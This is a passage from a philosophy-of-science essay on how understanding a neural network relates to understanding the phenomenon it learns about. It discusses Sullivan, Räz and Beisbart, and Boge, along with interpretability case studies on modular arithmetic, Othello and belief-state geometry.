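Knowing the target is of little use for understanding either property. A physicist who understood everything about the Z′ would be no better than anyone else at choosing the starting weights. This doesn't refute the dependence claim, which is only that understanding the phenomenon is necessary for understanding the network. But people may fail to understand a network because they don't understand these properties, so not every such failure should count as evidence for the claim.

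The third property, sensitivity to the training data, is more relevant. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment by Bengio and colleagues in which a network learned to sort shapes into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The experimenters first trained it on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to more varied shapes. How well the network did on new shapes depended on whether they used this order and when they switched. To design the experiment, the experimenters had to decide which shapes were easier, which they judged by how much the shapes varied. A researcher who saw only unlabelled numbers could record that the order mattered but would have trouble explaining why.

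However, sometimes the data matter in ways that no expert on the target would notice. Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and retraining on the altered data reversed the network's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images. Explaining this result requires knowing the exact pixel values in the training data, and a zoologist's understanding of what the photographs show would not help.

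The study of learning is therefore independent only to the extent that explanations of training stay the same when the data change. If one explanation of the speed of training, for example, held for proteins, tides and collisions, a researcher could give it without understanding any of them. If each needed its own explanation, the researcher would have to know at least how the data differ. Stein and Raidl know of no study that has tested this. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's change of rule is a small step towards such a test, but both of their rules were artificial.

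### Builders who don't know the target

People who build a network often know little about the subject it learns about. In *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that people can build and train a network for use in a science fairly independently of that science's theory, but that using and interpreting it there still relies on theory and background knowledge. They reject two more extreme views. The first, which they attribute to Napoletani and colleagues, is that prior understanding of the phenomenon plays no part in building the model. The second, from Hansen and Quinon, is that building and applying a model takes expert knowledge at every stage. Termine and colleagues object that Hansen and Quinon don't separate knowledge of the science from engineering skill.

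Boge similarly contrasts neural networks with traditional statistics. A statistician choosing between families of curves usually looks at the shape of the data first, which requires some insight into their structure. Someone choosing the number of layers in a network relies mostly on experience of what works for that kind of task.

Chang and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, using a standard training algorithm, and none of this is specific to particles. The physics came in through the simulation that produced the data, the choice of energies and momenta as inputs, and the choice of variables to plane away. The builder's knowledge of physics also mattered less for the deep network than for a simple one. A builder who had never heard of invariant mass would have scored 0.746 instead of 0.939 with the simple network, and 0.9885 instead of 0.9890 with the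 deep one.

Like the people who trained the weather networks, this builder is a counterexample to the dependence claim only if she understands how her network works. She would understand enough to explain the loss, the weight updates, the purpose of the hidden layers, and that the simple network fails because the useful clue is not a linear function of the inputs. So, like the analyst of the tide program, she is a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim.

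But suppose someone asks the builder how the network would do if the Z′ were 50% heavier. A physicist can foresee that the peak in m would move, and that a network trained to look for the old peak would probably miss the new one. The builder would have to simulate the new collisions, or get someone to do it for her, and see what happened. Hills's account requires a person to handle neighbouring cases like this one, and the builder falls short because she doesn't know about the target. So the moderate claim, that she understands the network *less well* than the physicist, still holds.

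Builders like her are only weak evidence for the dependence claim, even though they don't know the target and often can't explain what their networks do. The complexity that Stein and Raidl describe would leave her puzzled about training however much she knew about particles, and physicists who know the target well also complain that their networks are black boxes. A fairer test would give the same trained network to people with equal engineering skill, only some of whom understood the target, and compare how well they predicted the network's behaviour in new cases.

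## Whether understanding the phenomenon requires understanding the model

Physicists who complain that their networks are black boxes already know a lot about collisions, unlike the builder who had never heard of invariant mass. They want to use a network to learn more. The reverse claim is that they can't until they understand how the network works.

### Three networks that are equally opaque

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan denies that understanding a phenomenon requires understanding the model. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. Her starting point is Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters move to be near others of their own colour. We learn the same things about cities whether someone runs the model with coins on a checkerboard or as a computer program. When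 Schelling introduced it, nobody had shown that real people move house for such reasons, so it explained only how segregation *could* arise. Many years later, W. A. V. Clark found limited evidence that they do, and on Sullivan's view the model could help explain why actual cities are segregated only after that. Clark's evidence was about people and added nothing to our knowledge of how the model works.

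Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she takes to be equally opaque. Link uncertainty is low for the skin-lesion classifier because doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous. She thinks a doctor can use this network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for patients with white skin, who supplied most of the training images.

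Deep Patient, a network that predicts 78 diseases from medical records, has more link uncertainty. It was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will develop the disease. If they are right, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and a scientist who read its predictions as facts about the course of a disease would sometimes be wrong.

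Link uncertainty is highest for a network that Wang and Kosinski trained to identify sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this to support a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. But many of the features the network tracked were grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that this network gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation, even though it works in roughly the same way as the skin network.

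Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that link uncertainty matters, but it isn't evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because it keeps opacity the same throughout. Similarly, a gardener who keeps three plants in the same dark cupboard and waters them differently can learn that plants need water, but not that they can live without light.

Sullivan accepts that Schelling's model could hardly explain anything if all we knew about it was that mixed counters go in and clustered counters come out. How much we need to know about a model depends partly on what we already know about its target. A sealed box that computes factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) is of little use to someone who has never heard of factorials, but a climate modeller who knows what they are doesn't need to look inside. Sullivan thinks scientists know enough about their networks, because they know how they trained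 and tested them. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

### Succeeding for the wrong reason

Boge agrees with Räz and Beisbart, who replied that Sullivan's view is plausible only for a modest kind of understanding. They split her view into two theses. The positive thesis is that a model gives understanding of a phenomenon only if it is suitably linked to that phenomenon. The negative thesis is that scientists don't need to understand networks any better than they do now in order to understand phenomena with them. Räz and Beisbart reject the negative thesis but don't dispute the positive one.

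They think the comparison with factorials fails, because anyone who knows what a factorial is can state a short rule that covers every case. There is no such rule for recognising handwritten digits. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the standard benchmark gives the right answer for 70,000 images. The function that a trained network computes is also too complicated for anyone to state. So the user doesn't know which function the network computes, whereas Schelling chose his model's rules himself.

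Saliency maps don't help much, because each shows only how the output responds to small changes in a single image. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned and on the data it learned from, and some widely used methods failed.

Räz and Beisbart argue mainly that nobody fully understands why networks do well on new data. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled at random. The networks still fitted the training images well, which they could do only by memorising them. Presumably they could also have memorised the images with their original labels, so it is puzzling that training on those labels produced networks that worked on new images. A scientist who doesn't know why a network succeeds can't rule out that it relies on an accidental correlation, in which case the scientist can't learn from its predictions why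 the phenomenon occurs.

Sullivan could answer that an accidental correlation is a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, is finding out about the network. They conclude that the two problems can't be cleanly separated, since progress on either usually brings progress on the other. This seems right, and it is a stronger objection to Sullivan's view than the puzzle about new data. To solve that puzzle, Räz and Beisbart look to theorems that limit how badly a network can do. But these theorems usually assume the new data come from the same source as the training data. If every wolf from that source is standing in snow, a network that relies on snow can still perform within the theorem's limit. The scientist needs to know what this particular network relies on, and a general theory of why networks succeed might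 not supply that.

They grant Sullivan that networks can reveal correlations and suggest hypotheses, and that this gives scientists some objectual understanding. They are less persuaded by her suggestion that Deep Patient explains how it is possible for one model to predict so many diseases. That explanation concerns prediction and doesn't identify even a possible cause of any disease.

### An explanation that nobody can state

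Beisbart later gave a more systematic argument. On his account of explanatory understanding, a person understands why p only if she has a correct explanation, accepts it with some justification, and can use it. He asks whether a scientist meets these conditions in what he calls the simple setting, where she trains a network without much knowledge of the target and uses it to predict that p.

Suppose that p is that there will be a thunderstorm this evening, and that she used a network like those of Weyn and colleagues. She can write down its prediction as an argument:

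1. At noon, the weather variables had these values.
2. The evening values depend on the noon values in the way that the network's function f specifies.
3. So this evening the variables will have those values.

If someone could break down the second premise, they might find the law, cause or mechanism that an explanation needs. But nobody can tell whether it is there just by training and running the network. Another problem is that the conclusion is a long list of numbers, most of which may be irrelevant to the storm.

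A conventional weather simulation is also opaque in Humphreys's sense, but its programmers know which laws it contains, so Beisbart infers that this kind of opacity isn't the real problem. The scientist lacks a description, in terms of the weather, of what the network does. Reducing link uncertainty needn't provide one, because scientists could have excellent evidence that the network gets all its correlations right and still find no explanation in it.

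The scientist will struggle to meet the remaining conditions without an explanation she can state. She could accept, with some justification, that the network contains a correct explanation. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is, which doesn't help anyone get there unless Berta tells them. With practice, the scientist might come to sense which conditions lead the network to predict a storm. Or she could change the inputs and run it again, which looks like the ability to handle neighbouring cases that Hills requires. Beisbart counts neither as explanatory understanding. Her hunches don't come from an explanation, and if she has to run the network to get the answer, then at best she and the computer understand the storm together.

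Beisbart considers an apparent exception. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. He describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

Beisbart allows that networks can help in weaker senses. They can add to objectual understanding, as he and Räz also accept in their joint reply, and they can provide material for an explanation. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a random forest on monthly global temperatures and the factors that push temperatures up or down. The model reproduced the observed warming when they ran it with the human contribution to those factors, but not when they ran it without. If the model gets the relationships right, human activity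 is at least part of the cause.

This is hard to reconcile with a general version of the reverse claim. The inference requires no detailed knowledge of the forest's internals, though it does require knowing that nothing else relevant changed when they removed the human contribution. It identifies a cause but doesn't explain how greenhouse gases warm the air. Beisbart's conditions therefore support a narrower reverse claim, that extracting an explanation from a network requires understanding the network well enough to find it. Building an explanation from a network's outputs and other knowledge may not require this.

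### Through the network or around it

Beisbart summarises an earlier paper by Boge as describing three steps from a network's data to an understanding of the target. Scientists have to understand the inputs and outputs, establish what the network represents, and match this to the underlying mechanism. Beisbart finds the second step unclear. He also points out that a network could contain a quantity that matches the mechanism without using it to make predictions, so matching isn't enough.

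Boge now describes three paths by which scientists might reach understanding. He distinguishes the immediate aim of explaining a network from the ultimate aim, which depends on the setting. In a hospital, the ultimate aim may be to get patients to consent to the most reliable treatment. At one conference, a speaker asked the audience to imagine choosing between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot that nobody could explain, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. Boge thinks the ultimate aim in science is to understand the phenomenon, and that understanding the network is a useful means to that end.

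The tide program shows how the paths differ. On one, scientists work out the network's method and adopt it themselves. An investigator who found that the program adds up regular waves could look for regular waves in the records of other harbours. On another, scientists find out which variables matter and build a separate, explanatory model that makes the same predictions, as the oceanographer's account of the two bulges does. Boge cites work in particle physics by Faucett and colleagues, who compared a network's decisions with variables that physicists already understand. He warns that new data could be much harder than the well-understood benchmark data on which researchers have tried such methods.

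On the remaining path, scientists study the network's outputs without trying to explain the network, which Boge takes to be close to what Sullivan has in mind. He thinks this usually gives weaker understanding, though it can lead to explanations later. Suppose the operator of the tide program prints a year of predicted high tides, compares them with a calendar, and finds that the highest all come around new moon and full moon. The operator has never looked at the seven numbers but now has a strong reason to think that the Moon affects the sea. The gauge's record would have shown the same pattern less clearly, because storms disturb it.

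### Getting an answer from the whole model

The operator's inference was informal. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* tries to specify when a property of a model supports a conclusion about the world. In its running example, an imaginary researcher named Laura uses real data from Portuguese schools, where grades go from 0 to 20, to study how students' grades in Portuguese are related to their grades in mathematics. She first fits a straight line with a slope of 0.77, so an extra point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point more in mathematics. Then she trains a neural network that also uses all the other information about the students. The average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but nothing in the network corresponds to the slope.

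She can still answer her question by treating the network as a single function. A network that minimises squared error approximates an ideal predictor, m, which gives the average mathematics grade Y of students with attributes X. Let P be the Portuguese grade, which is one of those attributes. Then

E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P]

The left side is what Laura wants to know, the average mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade. The right side is the average of the ideal predictions for those students, so she puts her network in place of m and averages its predictions. The result suggests that the two grades are strongly related when the Portuguese grade is between about 8 and 17. Too few students fall outside this range for a reliable answer there.

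The inference is justified only if several conditions hold. Laura must be able to work out the answer from the ideal predictor and some knowledge of how the students' attributes are related. The students she averages over must be realistic. She must also estimate how far her network is from the ideal, and the suggested way to do this assumes that her training method would be right on average over many data sets, which nobody can test. Even then, the answer describes only an association, so she generally can't use a network of this kind to find out whether extra Portuguese lessons would *improve* a student's mathematics.

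So Laura needs some understanding of the model, but surprisingly little. She has to know what error the training minimised and how well the network predicts, but not what any unit does. She needs to know more about schools than about the network. For example, she adds copies of her data in which the Portuguese grades are up to three points higher or lower, because she knows that students have good and bad days and that teachers mark inconsistently. *Scientific Inference* also recommends several rounds of auditing before anyone draws conclusions from a model. An auditor distrusts the model and compares it with what people already know about the target, whereas a scientist who draws conclusions from it has to trust it. Scientists therefore need some understanding of the phenomenon before they can use the model to gain more.

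### A ring around a black hole

Astronomers face these problems with objects that nobody can visit. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that very different images fit them, so the imaging algorithms have to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. The astronomers ran several algorithms and trusted only the features that appeared consistently across them. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the results strongly favoured a ring. The bright spots on the ring appeared in different places depending on the algorithm, so the astronomers disregarded them.

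Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers could use opaque machine-learning methods in the same way. These methods might help with a backlog (the image published in 2025 used data from 2021). Doboszewski and Elder would trust them only where other methods provide an independent check, and they see little need for explainability where such a check exists. This supports Sullivan's idea that one should look beyond the model. But their conclusion is about reliability, and a person can have a reliable picture of a ring without understanding why the ring is there.

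To understand that, astronomers rely on simulations of hot plasma around the black hole. The collaboration compared its simulations of Sagittarius A* with eleven facts from observation, and none matched all eleven. Six variants seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test after a longer run. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the simulations' opacity matters because scientists can't confidently say which features are responsible for the successes and failures. Part of the difficulty is that scientists check the simulations against what they have inferred about Sagittarius A*, and check those inferences against the simulations. A network that learned from the simulations would have the same problem.

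### How to get out of the circle

Together, the dependence claim and the reverse claim could create a similar circle, in which a person would have to fully understand the target before understanding the network, and fully understand the network before understanding the target.

The word "before" is essential here, because a real circle needs a claim about order as well as a claim about what requires what. A person can't be a spouse unless someone else is one too, but two people can still marry because they become spouses at the same moment. Similarly, someone might come to understand a network and its target together, if a single discovery makes sense of both.

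One way out is to alternate between the model and the phenomenon, using a little understanding of one to gain a little more of the other. Suppose the analyst of the tide program knows only that a day lasts 24 hours. One wave's period of 12.00 hours is exactly half of that, which suggests the Sun. The analyst then doubles the other wave's period, 12.42 hours, and looks for something that recurs every 24.84 hours. The Moon does, because it crosses the sky about 50 minutes later each day. The Moon's wave is nearly three times as large as the Sun's, so the analyst has learned from the program that the Moon affects the tides in this harbour more than the Sun does. The analyst can learn this without completely understanding either the program or the sea.

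Taking turns can also go wrong. If the 12-hour wave really comes from the lock keeper's releases of water, the analyst will still attribute it to the Sun and conclude that the Sun raises a 0.7-metre tide in this harbour. Each step makes the next look more convincing, and the program's accurate predictions don't reveal the mistake. Räz and Beisbart are right that understanding a model and linking it to its target help each other, but a misreading of the model and a mistaken theory of the target can also reinforce each other.

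A second escape is that a target has many parts, so what someone needs to know to interpret a network may differ from what they hope to learn from it. Chang and colleagues knew enough physics to remove the invariant mass from their data, which exposed a further clue, the difference in rapidity between electrons and positrons. Sullivan makes a similar point about the skin network. Doctors who already know what many melanomas look like could use it to discover new visual patterns associated with the disease. Neither case requires knowing the answer in advance. This escape isn't available when the missing part is needed to make sense of the rest, and nobody can rule that out beforehand.

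The most reliable way out of the circle is to investigate the target without using the model. One could ask the lock keeper to take a week off and see whether the 12-hour wave disappears. Clark did something similar for Schelling's model when he studied people's actual preferences about neighbours, and Sullivan suggests clinical trials to follow up Deep Patient's predictions. Astronomers can't intervene on Sagittarius A*, and their observations haven't yet shown which parts of the simulations are wrong. This is probably why their circle is harder to break than the ones in medicine.

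Not every escape works for every version of the dependence claim. If no one could understand anything about a network without understanding its target, then studying the network could not be the first step toward understanding a target that nobody understands. Only independent experiments could provide that step. But the case of the analyst already counted against this strongest version. Sullivan rejects it too, saying that one can explain how a model is implemented without knowing how it maps onto the world.

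The moderate version, that people who don't understand the target understand the system less well, is unaffected. Taking turns depends on something like it, because the method works only if a little knowledge of the Moon improves the analyst's grasp of the program. The moderate version also fits Sullivan's sealed box, which is much less mysterious to someone who knows what factorials are.

The version about success also survives, but it implies that someone can establish that a network is reliable long before they can explain why. The harbour's operator could establish the program's reliability in a few weeks by comparing its predictions with the gauge. To explain its accuracy, the operator would have to leave the computer and look at the lock to find out whether the 12-hour wave comes from the Sun or from the lock keeper.

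## Networks taken apart when the task was already understood

Researchers have taken apart several small networks whose tasks they already understood. These cases can't show whether that understanding was necessary, because nobody gave the same networks to people who lacked it. But in two of the cases, researchers saw little in a network until they switched to a different description of its task, and then they saw a great deal. That comes close to a fair test, because the kind of network and the skills for studying it stayed roughly the same.

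### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, the total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face p is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add this way with p = 113. The network was a small transformer, which takes in a sequence of symbols and moves information between them by a mechanism called attention. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly began to get nearly all of the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

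Inside the trained network, they found a procedure that treats numbers as angles. For each input number a, the network looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. It does the same for b. It then combines the two with the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score of

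cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

which is largest when c is the right answer.

On a clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.866 and 1. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives a sine of −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to the angle 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The calculation needs no separate step for wrapping around, because 390° has the same cosine and sine as 30°.

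The trouble with a single wave is that the neighbouring hours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, not far behind the right answer's 1. A second wave with k = 5, which makes each hour worth 150°, separates them:

| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
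| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 on a single wave. The network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one per wave, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (one for each combination of a, b and c). The network did much worse when Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five waves from the scores, and slightly better when they deleted everything except the five waves.

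Nanda worked out the procedure by hand. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that this took a week and a half of staring at the weights, plus another week or two of refinement, and that the answer was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". According to his original write-up, *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, the key observation was that most of the activations were periodic, meaning that they rise and fall at regular intervals when plotted against a and b. This suggested Fourier analysis, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves. Nanda already understood modular addition in the way anyone who can read a clock does, but he had to find a less familiar description of it, as rotation around a circle.

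Someone who didn't know the task could perhaps have followed the same clue, but only if the numbers along the edges of the plot were in order. If the 113 input symbols were shuffled and unlabeled, the same activations would look like noise rather than a regular pattern.

Knowing the procedure also helped the researchers explain training. They measured how well the network would do on unseen pairs if it used only the five waves, and how badly it would do on the training pairs without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's performance hardly changed, but both measures showed it coming to rely on the waves. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when a penalty on large weights removed what was left of the memorised answers. This complicates Boge's separation of how a network learns from what it has learned, because the explanation of training is partly about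 the five waves, and nobody could have given it without first working out what the network had learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, notes that the Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

### Multiplication with the numbers in the wrong order

In one of the two cases where researchers changed their description of the task, the network multiplied instead of adding. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a network with the same design and settings to multiply numbers from 1 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in similar networks and reported that the networks used every frequency at once, which suggested a messier procedure than the one for addition. Nguyen found the same thing at first. None of the 512 hidden units had most of its activity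 at a single frequency.

Nguyen then reordered the numbers according to the powers of a single number. For some numbers, the successive powers leave every possible remainder except 0. For example, if the modulus is 7, the powers of 3, starting with the zeroth, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Each number from 1 to 6 therefore corresponds to a power of 3, and you can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. Since 2 corresponds to the second power and 4 to the fourth, their product corresponds to the sixth, which leaves the remainder 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. A slide rule also multiplies by adding, but with ordinary logarithms.

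When the 112 numbers were ordered as powers of 3, what had looked like noise became four waves, and 496 of the 512 units had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency. The network was apparently doing the same thing as the addition network, after relabelling the numbers. Nguyen reports the same mechanism for ten different moduli and for about 80% of random starting points. The evidence is weaker than for addition because it consists of patterns in the weights and activations, with no tests that delete the waves.

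The earlier researchers knew that the task was multiplication. One group had derived weights for the task that contained the powers, but did not connect them to the waves in trained transformers. Understanding a network therefore requires knowing the structure it uses as well as what its target is, and people can multiply competently all their lives without coming across that structure. This supports the moderate version of the dependence claim, that people understand a system less well if they don't understand its target.

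This case doesn't show that the knowledge has to come first. One of the four waves places all 112 numbers at different points around a circle, where each number is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor. An analyst who isolated that circle might have noticed the pattern and learned something about multiplication from the network. She would have ended up with the same knowledge of the target as Nguyen, but by a different route.

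Once someone has the right description, they can use it on quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a network that takes in images representing numbers and generates an image of the answer. The paper found periodic features in this network that combine by the same trigonometric identities.

### One task, several procedures

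In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They call the procedure that adds angles the Clock. In some of their networks, trained with p = 59, they found another, which they call the Pizza. It also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs.

On a clock face, 10 is at (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the point halfway between them is (0.25, 0.067). Its direction from the centre is 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock, which is the sum of 10 and 3. The halfway point between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, also 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line.

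The Pizza has a characteristic weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, although one adds up to 8 and the other to 10. In general, the score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

so the network is less sure of the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite. The Clock's score doesn't have the first factor. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the two apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on a − b. In a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant, it did. When they reduced this network's input to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula only 75%.

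They attribute the difference to the networks' architecture rather than to anything about addition. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. Networks with stronger attention tended towards the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to it. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along lines or on more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work. Someone who knew everything about modular addition would still have had to examine each network's internals to find out which procedure it used.

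McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed whether the procedures differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that all of them are versions of one scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a whole number below 91 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each wave in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates. On the clock, the wave with k = 1 favours 12, 1 and 2, the wave with k = 5 favours 6, 1 and 8, and only 1 is on both lists.

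Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and the other as a Pizza, and found the Pizza's disc of halfway points in both. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Their proof assumes that each unit in the first layer adds a wave in a to a wave in b, which they checked on many trained networks. They also found that a network that receives the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, keeps the two angles separate and doesn't form a disc.

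If they are right, the original account of the best-understood case in the field was wrong about an important step. Researchers found this possible mistake by examining more networks in new ways. Nobody learned anything about clock arithmetic between 2023 and 2025 that could have exposed it.

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, one team generalised the account of modular addition and reported that these networks followed it. Another team then took apart networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, which sorts permutations into groups. Both teams knew the mathematics of permutations well. When a task is mathematically rich, there are several natural explanations of how a network might do it, and an expert can be too quick to see a favourite one in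 the weights.

None of this refutes the dependence claim, which is only that understanding the target is necessary. But it does show that understanding the target only suggests what to look for in a network. Experiments on the internals are needed to show whether it's there.

### Whose discs are they?

The other case where a new description made a difference is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far. They gave it only sequences of square names, such as D3 and E3, without the rules or the board. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure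 Across Linear Directions* (2026), the training data contained 20 million games.

Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer did well, but linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, did badly. This suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But the probe might have computed the board state when the network hadn't, a doubt that the 2026 overview *Agentic Large Language Models* describes.

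Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best results from any layer were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
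| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

(Always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.)

The exclusive-or function of the staircase light explains most of this pattern. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. To work out a disc's colour, a probe therefore has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, as the staircase light combines its two switches. A probe with a hidden layer can do that, but a weighted sum can't. So the more powerful probe was probably doing some of the computation itself, by translating the network's description of the board into the one the researchers had in mind.

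Anyone could also work out from the rules of Othello why "mine" and "yours" suit the task, although the colours of the discs distract from this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that to tell whether a move is legal, you only need to know which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The same rule then applies to both players, whereas describing the discs as black and white requires two mirror-image rules and keeping track of whose turn it is.

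The result is therefore evidence only about which description of the target is right for the network's task. This network had to find legal moves for the player about to move. A network that predicted the final number of black discs might well store the colours instead.

The researchers also checked that the network uses this description. They pushed its activations in the direction that stood for "mine" on a certain square when the disc there was the opponent's. Measured against the legal moves on the board with that disc flipped, the network's predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the push.

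The method relies heavily on knowledge of the target. Training a probe requires the correct state of all 64 squares after every move, which means applying the rules about flipping. Judging the probe's accuracy also requires knowing the game. Part of the board is easy to predict from the list of moves, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which rechecked the result, compared the probe with a guess made as if discs never flipped. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" still closed 92% of the gap between that guess and perfect accuracy. Choosing this comparison required knowing that flipping is the hard part of Othello.

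Even with the right description, the usual account of OthelloGPT is incomplete. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises that account: the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg increasingly found positions where the legal moves appeared in earlier layers than the complete board did. They suggest that the network may also use simpler rules that don't need the whole board, because late in the game most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. This guess also depends on knowing how games of Othello end.

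### A shape worked out in advance

In the cases so far, researchers looked at the network first and then searched for a description that fitted. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues instead derived a shape from the process that generates the data, and then looked for that shape in the activations.

A coin example illustrates the idea. Suppose someone you can't see is tossing one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and has a 20% chance of swapping coins after each toss. At first, either coin is equally likely. If the first toss is heads, the chance that it came from the heads-heavy coin is 0.9, and the chance that they hold that coin after a possible swap is 0.74. If the next toss is tails, this chance falls to about 0.34 after another possible swap. This probability is your belief state, and it contains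 everything from the past tosses that helps predict the next one.

With three hidden states instead of two, a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, an ideal observer's possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from this process. They then looked for a linear map from its activations to the triangle, and the resulting points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The fit was better for versions of the network with lower loss.

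It's hard to imagine anyone finding the fractal without knowing the process. The activations have many dimensions, and the fractal appears only in a particular flat slice of them, which the researchers found using belief states they had already calculated. An analyst with only the weights would have had no reason to choose that slice.

However, the researchers had to know how the *data* were produced. For an invented process like Mess3, this is the same as knowing the target. For a network that learns from photographs, someone could know everything about the animals in them but little about how the photographer chose the pictures. A prediction of what the network ought to represent would have to account for those choices.

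### Success for the wrong reason

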